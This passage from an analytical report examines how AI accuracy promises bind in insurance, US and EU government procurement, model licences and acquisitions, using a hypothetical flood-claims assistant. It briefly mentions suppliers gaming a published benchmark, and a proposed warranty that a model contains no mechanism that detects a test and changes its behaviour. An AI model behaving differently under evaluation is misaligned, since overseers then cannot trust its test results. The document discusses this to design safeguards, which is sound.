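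Armilla's liability policy has a different trigger, an AI tool performing worse than initially expected. Armilla AI's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a repost of a Financial Times article, describes cover for damages and legal fees when a customer or other third party sues over such a tool. The insurer has to judge that the tool underperformed, for example by giving correct information 85% of the time after starting at 95%, so a single mistake is not enough. According to GARP, a risk managers' association, Armilla built the product by adding a warranty to a professional liability policy. An adviser quoted by GARP considers it closer to a performance guarantee than to traditional insurance.

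This trigger depends on how far accuracy falls, so a chatbot that starts at 85% and stays there has met expectations, even though it is as bad as the one in Armilla's example. The trigger can also miss a single large loss. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented, and Armilla said it would have covered the cost if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. But a chatbot can invent one very expensive discount while its average accuracy remains at 95%. A company worried about such losses would be better served by cover triggered by the harm itself rather than by a drop in accuracy.

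### Exclusions and limits in late 2026

Many insurers are instead excluding AI from existing policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. Form CG 40 47 excludes from general liability cover any bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from cover for products and completed work. A lawyer quoted in the article had seen a growing number of insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 80% of AI exclusion forms, including some insurers' own.

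Once an insurer applies such an exclusion, test results no longer help, because a company with an error rate of 0.5% loses the same cover as one with a rate of 10%. The wording may also be broad. Lyons expects disputes over its scope, and one could arise if a product injures someone after an engineer used a chatbot for one step of the design. The claims assistant is less exposed to these particular exclusion forms because its mistakes mostly cause financial loss, which general liability policies do not usually cover. The company buying the assistant has more reason to check its own professional liability policy.

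Insurance coverage for AI remains uneven. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies did not mention AI and that there was no clear standard. In November, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quoted Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell risk evidence to insurers, as saying that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding it. New sellers are entering the market. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to *AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026).

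*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares the possible effect of losing AI cover to that in oil shipping, where nearly all major terminals turn away tankers without liability insurance. Most business uses of AI face no comparable rule, so the effect is likely to be more gradual.

Trout and colleagues consider exclusions a healthy correction, since insurers had never priced AI into the old policies, but they want insurers to replace the excluded cover with explicit AI cover. They recommend that insurers conduct or require regular performance tests and red-teaming, and factor the scores into their prices. They would still exclude some risks that could affect many customers at once, especially failures of the underlying model.

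That last recommendation could remove much of the cover a buyer wants. If the claims assistant invents a policy term, the error may come from the underlying model, the supplier's prompts or the document search. A test of the whole assistant measures how often it is wrong, not which part caused the errors. The paper acknowledges that insurers could not enforce this exclusion without detailed logs, and suggests that investigators might rerun prompts on the bare model. Even then the cause may be unclear, because a model can make a mistake once and not repeat it. A buyer whose premium depends on the error rate of the whole assistant should be wary of a policy that excludes errors from its largest component.

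Coverage limits are also low. A broker told the Financial Times in 2025 that a $5 million technology policy might include only $25,000 for AI. Specialist AI policies now offer up to $50 million, but Trout and colleagues estimate that the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much. They believe combined cover for one company could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. But they admit that insurers compete by keeping data to themselves, so I would treat 2030 as an aspiration.

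AIUC's employees expect performance guarantees to make up a shrinking share of AI cover, though they give no figures. The head of AI underwriting at Mosaic, which sells these guarantees, told The Royal Gazette that the spread of AI in lending, valuation and fraud detection had increased demand, and that the product already had a claims history. Both could be right, since guarantees can grow while other AI cover grows faster. AIUC sells the broader kind of policy, so it benefits if people accept the forecast. There is still good reason to believe it, because a guarantee needs a stable task, past data and a measurable outcome, and an agent that handles email, orders and payments may have none of these. Munich Re has also extended aiSure to legal liabilities such as discrimination and copyright infringement, where the loss may depend on a court's decision as well as a score.

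## Government procurement: bids, acceptance tests and the buyer's own benchmarks

A US federal agency buying the claims assistant for its flood insurance programme can put the 2% clause in its contract, as a private buyer can, but it may also have much stronger rights. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs purchasing contracts that agencies across the government use. Since October 2026, its terms for buying large language models (LLMs) have let the government test a supplier's model and suspend its use at any time. A supplier that knowingly gives the agency a false test result may also have to pay three times the government's loss.

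### Where a result binds during a purchase

A test result usually first appears in the supplier's bid. If the supplier claims an error rate of 1.4% and the figure is false, a losing bidder can challenge the award before the Government Accountability Office. The office treats a misrepresentation as material if the agency relied on it and it probably had a significant effect on the evaluation. The supplier can then lose the contract, even if the final terms don't include the figure.

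The agency can also test the products before choosing one, for example by giving every bidder the same 100 closed claim files. Federal rules require the agency to announce the factors it will use to judge bids, so it must disclose that accuracy counts, but it can keep the files secret.

The next stage is acceptance, when the agency decides whether the delivered system conforms to the contract. Under the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, the agency may test what the supplier delivers and require repair or replacement at no extra cost. If that is not possible, it can seek a lower price. These rights help only as far as the contract specifies what the product must do. Under the 2% clause, an assistant fails the acceptance test if it gives eleven wrong answers. It would be hard for any assistant to fail if the contract asked only for an "AI assistant for flood claims".

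After acceptance, the agency must act on a defect within a reasonable time after it discovered or should have discovered it, and before the item's condition changes substantially. This rule works better for a truck than for a hosted model that the supplier updates every month. A supplier could argue in June that the assistant the agency accepted in March no longer exists, so the agency needs the retest that the 2% clause requires after each change.

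For the monitoring stage, agencies write a *quality-assurance surveillance plan* listing what they will check, how and how often. The flood agency might have two experienced handlers mark 100 of the assistant's answers each month. The plan is for the agency's own staff, so the contract itself has to state what a bad month costs the supplier. The sample also needs to be large enough to reveal excess errors. In a sample of 100 answers, an assistant with a true error rate of 4%, twice the promised maximum, has about a 23% chance of making no more than two errors, and so would pass.

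### The budget office's three memos

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it.

M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An assistant that helps decide whether a family receives money for a flooded house would probably qualify. The agency must test such a system before deployment under conditions that reflect its expected use, assess its impact, and monitor it afterwards. If the agency can't inspect the model, it can query the service and check the answers, or send the supplier test data and get the results back.

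These duties fall on the agency, which cannot perform them without the supplier's cooperation. M-25-22 therefore encourages performance-based contracting, including surveillance plans, and contract terms that let the agency keep testing and monitoring the system. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, points out that the memo also directs agencies to let vendors complete their own testing and evaluation where appropriate.

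The third memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, implements an executive order under which agencies may buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Agencies must obtain basic documents from suppliers, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card, which describes how the developer built and tested the product. If they need more, they can ask about the supplier's evaluations. A supplier may therefore have to deliver benchmark scores that the developer first published for general readers.

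The flood agency could use the 2% clause to test part of the first principle, since an answer about a claim is usually right or wrong under the policy. The second principle is much harder to test. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the terms "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" are subjective and lack testable criteria.

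### The GSA clause from draft to policy

GSA turned these principles into a standard contract clause, numbered 552.239-7001. The first draft, published on 6 March as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government the right to run automated assessments of the system "at any time using its own benchmarks", for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. The assessments covered the system as deployed and configured for government users, so a supplier could not answer a bad result with a good score for the model alone. The supplier had to provide the tools for running the tests. The government could choose whether to share the results with the supplier, and it had no duty to disclose the questions or methods.

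Under the March draft, the government could respond to poor results by suspending the system until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed any "performance issues". It could also charge the supplier the reasonable costs of decommissioning the system, but only if it terminated the contract for cause over a failure to comply with the unbiased AI principles.

GSA published a revised draft of its proposed AI data-safeguarding clause on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the draft keeps the government's right to run unannounced tests, but requires it to reveal its benchmarks and methods when it cites biased AI as the basis for an adverse action. The government could charge decommissioning costs only if the supplier failed to fix the problem after specific written notice, and the contracting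 officer would have to cap those costs in advance.

These protections were incomplete. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement noted that the draft set no period for repairs, did not define "failure to remediate" and left the cap as a blank percentage. It proposed a repair period of 30 or 60 days from written notice. The June draft was also stricter in one respect, because it required the supplier to "ensure" compliance with the principles, whereas the March version had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. No supplier can guarantee that an LLM will always be truthful, so even a careful one would eventually have been in breach.

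GSA announced the clause's final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA has not completed formal rulemaking, and issued the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its standing acquisition rules. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or codifies it through rulemaking, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

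| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's duty on truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure it | Must "ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's own tests | At any time | At any time | Government reserves the right to automated assessments |
| Suspension | Until the supplier addresses performance issues | Until the supplier addresses performance issues | At any time |
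| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap | Only after written notice and failure to repair; officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The final text also dropped most references to the unbiased AI principles, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Will does not say whether the June draft's rules on notice, repair and disclosure survived, so a supplier should check for them before signing.

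The final clause lets the government suspend the assistant without a failed test. The government can also end most contracts for its own convenience if it pays for the work done and certain costs of stopping. A benchmark result is therefore most important when the two sides argue over who pays. On a $4 million order, the cap limits the supplier's share of decommissioning costs to $1 million. A supplier that saw a 5% chance of paying the full $1 million might add $50,000 to its price.

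The supplier must notify the government within seven days of a material change that materially degrades the model's performance or truthfulness, weakens its safeguards or increases bias. Under the June draft, the seven days ran from when the supplier *identified* the change. This gave an advantage to a supplier that never tested, because it could say it didn't know of changes that retesting the assistant after every update would often have revealed. An agency can remove this advantage by requiring a test after each update.

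### Secret benchmarks and the right to contest them

The main argument for a secret benchmark is that suppliers can prepare for a public one. If the flood agency published its 500 test files, a supplier could load the correct answers into the assistant's document store. The assistant would then make no errors on the test, even if it got 5% of other claims wrong. With 500 fresh files drawn at random, the same assistant would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing. A 2024 budget-office memo, which M-25-21 later replaced, warned agencies that a model can look better than it is if its developer trained it on the test data. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies and opposed GSA's approach, acknowledged that the government does not want companies to build models that pass only a specific test.

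Benchmarks are hard to keep secret when the supplier hosts the system, because the test questions pass through its servers. The March draft dealt with this by classifying the benchmarks as government data, which suppliers could not use to train or improve their models, and by restricting when the supplier's staff could look at such data. If a supplier ignored these rules, the agency might notice only that scores on old questions had improved much more than scores on new ones.

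The association objects that suppliers cannot work towards a standard they do not know. A supplier could spend heavily on compliance and still lose the contract because an agency interpreted the principles differently. The association expects suppliers to raise their prices to cover this risk, and small firms without large legal departments not to bid. It also fears that a new administration could change the tests, or that an official could use them against a company after a difficult negotiation. It cites Anthropic's court case against the Department of War as evidence that arbitrary decisions are possible. The association filed a brief supporting Anthropic in that case.

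Civil-liberties groups share some of this concern. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but says that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause is less open to political misuse than the drafts were, but that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

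Repeated testing also makes a chance failure more likely. An assistant with a true error rate of 1.5% has a 44% chance of failing at least once in a year of quarterly tests, and about an 83% chance if the agency tests it monthly. An agency that can test as often as it likes and need not report the passes can eventually find a failure in almost any system near the threshold. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to limit the frequency of tests and give advance notice. Limiting the frequency, or counting all the tests together, would help. Advance notice is riskier, because a supplier could temporarily switch the agency to a more expensive model.

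The alliance would also replace the government's secret benchmarks with widely accepted public ones. That would give suppliers certainty but again let them prepare for the test. The Association for Competitive Technology has a better proposal, that the government provide a fixed, high-level description of its benchmarks when it signs the contract. The flood agency could say that it will draw 500 files at random from the past year, define a wrong answer, and state that eleven errors mean failure, while keeping the files secret. If the assistant failed, the agency could then show the supplier the files it got wrong, let the supplier dispute the marking, and use fresh files for the next test.

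This compromise works well for claims because the agency closes thousands of files a year and can reveal some without running out. It is harder for ideological bias, where staff have to write new questions and people disagree about the right answers. But that disagreement is the strongest reason to show the supplier the basis of a finding. Without it, a supplier can't check a finding of "unsolicited ideological content" the way it can check whether the assistant misread a flood exclusion.

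Even full disclosure may not help a company that only adapts someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that neutrality and accuracy depend largely on the underlying model, which such a company cannot retrain. It asked GSA to make suppliers liable only for problems connected with their own configuration or conduct. That limit is reasonable for deciding who pays, but an agency still needs to be able to stop using a bad system regardless of who caused the fault.

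According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the main supplier can show compliance with the final clause through its subcontractors' attestations, the terms of its subcontracts and records of its own checks. The coalition had warned that major model developers do not usually write individual attestations for customers. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, so it should override a licence term that forbids testing.

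### False test results and the False Claims Act

Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover money from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or makes a false statement material to one. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. If a supplier won a contract with a false test score, its later invoices can be false claims even if they accurately charge the agreed price.

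The supplier must have acted *knowingly*, which includes actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. In *SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the defendant itself knew and believed. A supplier that honestly reports 1.4% and later scores 2.3% has not violated the Act merely because the results differ. It would face a much greater risk of liability if it had run ten tests and presented the best one as typical, or had repeated a developer's score after its own pilot showed 6%.

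The false statement must also be *material*, meaning it has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of doing so. M-26-04 tells agencies to make compliance with the unbiased AI principles material to eligibility and payment. This helps the government, but the Supreme Court held in *Escobar* (2016) that such a label is relevant but not decisive. The court added that if the government pays in full despite knowing that a supplier has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

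Under *Escobar*, an agency that tests in secret can weaken its own fraud claim. Suppose the flood agency's own benchmark shows a 6% error rate in April, but the agency tells nobody and pays the invoices until December. If it later accuses the supplier of fraud for claiming a 1.4% error rate in its bid, the supplier can argue that the agency knew the true rate and paid anyway. The agency would be in a stronger position if it had notified the supplier in April.

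The government can recover three times its damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025 that penalty was between about $14,000 and $28,600. Suppose the agency paid twelve false invoices totaling $2 million for an assistant worth $1.5 million. Its loss is $500,000, so the supplier would owe $1.5 million plus at least $170,000 in penalties. If a court found the assistant was worth nothing to the agency, the tripled damages would be $6 million.

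The nearest precedents come from cybersecurity, where defence contractors report a score from −203 to 110 for how fully they have implemented 110 security controls. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, but it did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. It settled for $4.6 million in 2025. The eleven-month delay after the consultant's warning was probably the best evidence that the company knew its reported score was wrong. An AI supplier whose later tests contradict its bid should correct the bid promptly.

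In the Georgia Tech case, the government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" environment rather than for any system that would hold the defence information. In 2025, an affiliated research corporation agreed to pay $875,000. A supplier that tests one configuration of the claims assistant and delivers another could face a similar allegation.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court decided how the Act applies to a wrong score. AI scores are also harder to judge than security controls. An investigator can usually establish whether a company had a control, but a sound AI test can give a different score each time it is run. Claims over AI are therefore more likely to succeed where the supplier hid bad results, changed the system or misdescribed the test than where it only reported a score that was too high.

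The final GSA clause may reduce the risk, since a wrong answer from a model does not by itself make the supplier's promise of "reasonable efforts" false. But Will reports that suppliers must still provide documentation and testing methods on request. What they write there is a statement of fact, and the Act can apply if it is knowingly false and affects payment.

### The European Union's model clauses

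In March 2025 a group of public-sector procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, published updated model contractual clauses for buying AI. The full version covers high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and a lighter version covers other systems. Public bodies can choose whether to use the clauses.

The high-risk version turns many of the AI Act's requirements into duties that the supplier owes to the buyer, including those on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. The parties record the system's accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in an annex. The supplier must also cooperate with audits by the buyer or someone acting for it. If a European flood insurance authority bought the claims assistant, it could put the 2% threshold and the definition of a wrong answer in the annex. The supplier would then know the standard from the start, and the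 authority could still keep the test files secret.

However, the model clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to other terms. An authority that fills in the annex but adds nothing else would have a clear accuracy promise but no agreed remedy if the supplier breaks it. By contrast, an American agency that uses the GSA clause alone can suspend the assistant and may recover some of its costs, but the clause sets no maximum error rate. The agency has to add one if it wants the supplier to commit to a 2% limit.

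## Licences: disclaimers, testing bans and changing models

The GSA clause overrides a supplier's commercial terms, but a private company that licenses an AI model usually has to accept such terms. The supplier of the claims assistant is in this position because it builds the assistant on a large language model licensed from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. These developers advertise their models' test scores but promise very little about accuracy in their contracts.

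### What model providers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the service "as is". Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free" or that the service is fit for any particular purpose. Customers must judge whether the outputs suit their use, and must warn their own users to check factual statements independently.

OpenAI also refuses to promise accurate outputs. But its May 2025 services agreement includes one useful warranty, that the services will conform "in all material respects" to their documentation, including documentation that OpenAI makes public. A newer version took effect in January 2026. It keeps the twelve-month limit on damages and the five-day exit window shown below, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents.

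| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None | Material conformity with documentation |
| Limit on most damages | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Earlier statements outside the contract | Superseded | Superseded |
| Provider's right to leave without a breach | At any time, on 30 days' notice | No general right |
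| Customer's right to leave after a harmful update | May leave at any time | Must act within five business days of OpenAI's notice, then give 30 days' notice |

The advertised scores are much more specific. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for one of its strongest models, lists a score of 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, against 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also lists 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Most scores come from each model's highest effort setting, which a customer may not want to pay for. The cybersecurity and protein design figures in the Fable 5.2 column are for a different product, Mythos 5.2.

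To hold a provider to a published score, a customer has to show that the score became part of the contract. The "entire agreement" clause is a bigger obstacle than "as is" wording, which does not necessarily defeat an express warranty. Anthropic's terms supersede all other understandings about the service and do not expressly incorporate the company's launch pages.

OpenAI's customers have a better argument, because they can say a published test report is public documentation. OpenAI could reply that "documentation" ordinarily means technical instructions, that a score records a past test, and that it expressly refused to promise accuracy. That reply is probably stronger for an error rate than for a documented feature, such as the maximum file length a model can read.

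A customer with enough bargaining power can avoid the argument by putting the 2% clause in the order form. Under OpenAI's agreement, the order form prevails over the standard terms if they conflict. The same clause in the customer's own purchase order would have no effect, because the agreement excludes purchase order terms.

Neither type of clause gives much protection to a provider that lies about a score. Both companies' terms choose California law for most customers outside Europe. California does not let a party contract out of liability for its own fraud, and in *Riverisland* (2013) the state's Supreme Court held that the parol evidence rule does not exclude evidence of fraud. A customer could therefore have a claim if it relied on a score that the provider knew was false. It would have no fraud claim over an honest score that poorly predicted how the model would perform on the customer's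 own files.

Even a customer with a good contract claim may recover little. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). If each claim file uses 30,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, the model costs 32 cents per file, or $32,000 a year for 100,000 files. The supplier could recover at most roughly that amount from Anthropic. In the insurance section's pricing example, a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would cost the buyer another $200,000 a year.

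### Bans on testing and publishing

Some licences also stop customers from testing a product or publishing the results. The best-known restriction comes from the database industry. In 1982 David DeWitt and two colleagues at the University of Wisconsin developed a benchmark for databases and published results for several, including Oracle's, which was very slow. Dyck (2002), in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History*, reports DeWitt's recollection that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, telephoned the department chair and demanded that he fire DeWitt, but the university did not.

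Oracle then banned its customers from publishing benchmarks, and most other database companies copied this "DeWitt clause". Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) cites the clause as a main reason published comparisons often don't name the products. Databricks, itself a database company, dropped its version that year.

A typical DeWitt clause restricts publishing test results, not running the tests. The Microsoft SQL Server licence quoted in Brent Ozar Unlimited's *The DeWitt Clause* requires written approval before a customer discloses benchmark results to a third party. Such a term could matter even to a buyer that only wants to know whether the product works. If the claims assistant came with one, the buyer would need approval to show benchmark results to its liability insurer or any outside expert it asked to check them. The buyer should negotiate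 an exception for them, and for courts and arbitrators.

It is uncertain how far courts will enforce these bans. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which sold McAfee antivirus software, from using one. The court objected mainly because the wording could mislead customers about their legal rights, so the decision does not make every such ban invalid.

A ban on testing itself is worse for the buyer. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, describe a start-up that offered a prominent law school a licence for a generative AI platform. The terms prohibited any "test or review", even though the school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee. The start-up removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that either the school had more leverage than it expected or the restriction was boilerplate. Under the budget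 office's memos, a federal agency could not have accepted such a ban for a system affecting people's rights.

This is a single story about an unnamed company, so it doesn't show how common such bans are. The restrictions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's main terms don't include a general ban on testing. Such a ban would fit badly with terms that make customers responsible for checking outputs.

If the claims supplier combined its 2% promise with a ban on testing, the promise would be almost worthless. Suppose the assistant answers 8,000 files in a month and gets 240 wrong, an error rate of 3%. The handlers correct most mistakes as they work but record only 90 of them. From its records, the buyer would calculate an error rate of about 1.1%, well within the promise. To estimate the true rate, it would have to check a random sample of answers, which the licence forbids. It might get the supplier's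 own test results by suing, but it would have to start an expensive case without knowing whether it had a good one.

Some companies have replaced their bans with conditions. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes a term that lets AWS, Amazon's cloud business, benchmark the products of customers who benchmark its own, whatever those customers' licences say. The database company PlanetScale adopted a similar term when it dropped its DeWitt clause. According to Dicken's *Transparency in benchmarking*, customers may now publish tests of most PlanetScale features if they use a fair method and disclose everything needed to replicate them.

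The replication condition would discourage misleading tests of AI products too, but the claims buyer couldn't publish 500 files containing its customers' personal information. It could instead let the supplier or an independent tester inspect the files under a confidentiality agreement.

### When the underlying model changes

Application firms often pass a model provider's disclaimers on to their own customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* records three software agreements that bind the customer to the "most current version" of Anthropic's terms and repeat its warning about relying on factual statements. IPsoft, which sells business software with AI features, tells customers that they must also follow third-party providers' terms and that it has not tested or verified the outputs.

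If the claims supplier copied such wording into a contract with the 2% clause, it could later argue that the buyer had agreed not to rely on any answer without checking it. The contract should state that the 2% clause takes priority over that wording. It should also specify which version of any passed-on terms applies, since Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice and the buyer might never see the notice.

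During the contract, the provider may also replace or retire the underlying model, alter its safeguards, or suspend access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, underwent both a change in safeguards and a suspension of access. Software called classifiers screened each request for risky subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own applications, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests. Customers who connected their own software to Fable 5 received a refusal unless they had set up a fallback.

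This could change a test result substantially. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports results from the testing firm Vals AI. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its overall score on Vals AI's main index changed little, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The article also notes that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

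Most insurance claims don't involve these subjects, but a claim over a ransomware attack or a chemical injury might trigger a classifier. Suppose the assistant makes errors on 1.5% of files with its main model and 6% with the fallback. If 5% of files go to the fallback, the overall error rate is about 1.7%. If the provider makes the classifier stricter and that share rises to 15%, the error rate rises to about 2.2%, even though the main model has not changed.

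Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it did so to comply with an export control order, received on 12 June, that covered all foreign nationals, including those it employed. On 30 June it announced that the government had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day (quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). Anthropic's current terms exclude liability for such a suspension, so an application firm without a tested fallback would have had no product for nearly three weeks and no claim for its losses.

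The 2% clause requires a new test only if the supplier changes something in Schedule A, but the model provider may make the change. A better clause would require a test after any relevant change, whoever makes it. The supplier should also run a small set of files through the assistant every week, because the provider may not announce every change.

Suppose the provider retires the model on 1 June and the supplier switches to its successor. In the new test, the assistant makes 20 errors in 500 files, and the supplier can't repair it within thirty days. The buyer ends the contract and recovers the year's fees, say $600,000. The supplier recovers nothing from the provider, which never promised that the old model would stay available or that the new one would work equally well on insurance claims. Without the 2% clause, the buyer would bear the cost of the wrong answers, and the provider would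 still pay nothing.

**Version pinning** is a supplier's promise to keep using one named version of a model. The promise does not bind the model's provider, so a supplier should not promise to keep a version for twelve months if the provider can withdraw the service on 30 days' notice. The supplier has much more control if it runs a model with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) on its own computers, but it must then pay to run the model and may have to accept a weaker one.

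**Notice and re-test** terms let the parties check for problems before they switch versions. OpenAI's agreement gives five business days' notice, which is too short. If an experienced handler needs half an hour to mark each answer, 500 answers take 250 hours, or about a week of full-time work for seven handlers. OpenAI also has to give notice only if an update "materially reduces" functionality, and it could reasonably doubt that an increase in one customer's error rate from 1.5% to 2.5% meets that standard. The supplier should negotiate a period when both versions are available and run them on the same files.

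A **pass-through warranty** gives the buyer the benefit of whatever the provider has promised the supplier. Under Anthropic's standard terms, that would not include any promise about accuracy. OpenAI's documentation warranty would give the buyer more, but OpenAI's agreement doesn't let third parties enforce it, so the supplier would have to promise to pursue the claim and hand over any money it recovers.

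**Termination rights** limit future losses but do not pay for past ones, and a supplier can lose its customer while still owing money to its model provider. A minimum spending commitment to OpenAI, for example, is generally non-cancellable, even if the supplier's customer leaves because an update made the assistant worse. A supplier that lets its customer leave after a failed test should try to get the same right from its provider, including release from the unpaid minimum.

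### Why suppliers refuse to promise results

*AI Deliverables and Liability*, an article by the law firm Morgan Lewis on contracts for work produced with AI, sets out three common objections from suppliers. AI outputs are probabilistic, so some will be wrong. Results also depend heavily on what the customer puts in and how it uses the outputs. And a supplier that charges a modest fee can't reasonably accept unlimited liability for errors that may surface long after delivery.

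The first objection is a good reason not to promise that every answer will be right, but the 2% clause commits the supplier only to limiting the number of errors. A supplier worried about failing by chance can ask for a larger sample or charge for that risk.

Customer inputs are a more serious problem. If the customer uploads unreadable scans or an outdated policy, the supplier shouldn't have to pay for the resulting mistakes. The contract can exclude such files from the test if it defines them in advance. Otherwise the supplier could look through the wrong answers afterwards and find something unusual about each file to justify excluding it.

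The objection about cost is strongest for the model provider. In the example above, the provider earns $32,000 a year from the claims assistant. If it saw a 10% chance that an update would make it liable for $200,000, it would need another $20,000 a year to cover the expected cost, an increase of more than 60%. The provider also doesn't control the supplier's prompts or policy database, and it may never see the test files.

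Buyers reply that the supplier chose to use AI, selected the model and is best placed to test the result. Morgan Lewis recommends giving each risk to the party that controls it. The supplier would be responsible for meeting the specification and testing the product, and the customer for its own data, its changes to the product and any human review it agreed to perform. Ordinary defects could remain under the contract's general limit on damages, with repair as the first remedy.

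Under this principle, the claims assistant's supplier is responsible to the buyer for the choice of model. The supplier cannot control the provider's updates, but it can choose another provider, keep a fallback ready and test before switching, while the buyer can do none of these. The principle also suggests that the provider could reasonably refuse to guarantee accuracy on insurance claims but promise to keep a named version and its safeguards unchanged for a stated period, with exceptions for emergencies and legal orders. The supplier could then price its own 2% promise with much more confidence.

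### Warranties when one company buys another

A company that acquires an AI business faces similar problems on a larger scale, because false test results may have inflated the price of the whole company. Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts* reports that buyers now seek AI warranties even when AI is not important to the target's business. These warranties can cover the target's testing and monitoring policies and its rights to training data.

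Reed Smith recommends that a company being acquired represent that it has red-teamed its systems and repaired or disclosed every material finding. The company would also represent that its models contain no mechanism, "whether intentionally embedded or emergent", that is likely to detect a test and change the model's behaviour in ways that undermine the assessment. The buyer could run its own adversarial tests before completing the purchase, with an advance agreement that a bad result would require repairs, lower the price or let the buyer withdraw. Reed Smith also suggests holding back part of the price for 18 to 24 months to cover problems that appear later.

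The representation about emergent behaviour is very demanding. If the claims supplier were for sale, its owners could truthfully describe their own tests, but they could not know everything about a model they rent. They would probably offer to represent only that they knew of no such behaviour, which would leave the buyer with the risk of any undiscovered behaviour.

Testing before purchase can also weaken a buyer's warranty claim. If the buyer finds a 4% error rate, completes the purchase anyway and then sues because the seller warranted a rate of at most 2%, the seller will argue that the buyer knew the warranty was false. Jurisdictions differ on whether such a claim can succeed, so the purchase contract should state whether the buyer's knowledge affects its right to compensation.

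## How binding results change what suppliers do

A buyer that writes the 2% clause into its contract wants its money back if the assistant turns out to be bad. It may also hope the clause will lead to a better assistant in the first place. Economic theory gives this hope some support, because keeping the promise costs a supplier less if its product is good. But a supplier whose fees depend on a test also has less reason to work on anything the test leaves out.

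### Promises that only a good supplier can afford

Two suppliers each offer the buyer a claims assistant for $600,000 a year. One assistant gets 1.5% of files wrong and costs $450,000 a year to supply, while the other gets 3% wrong and costs $350,000. On the loss figures from the insurance section's pricing example, the better assistant would save the buyer $150,000 a year in wrong payments, more than the extra $100,000 it costs to supply. But both suppliers call their products accurate, and at the same price the supplier of the worse assistant earns more.

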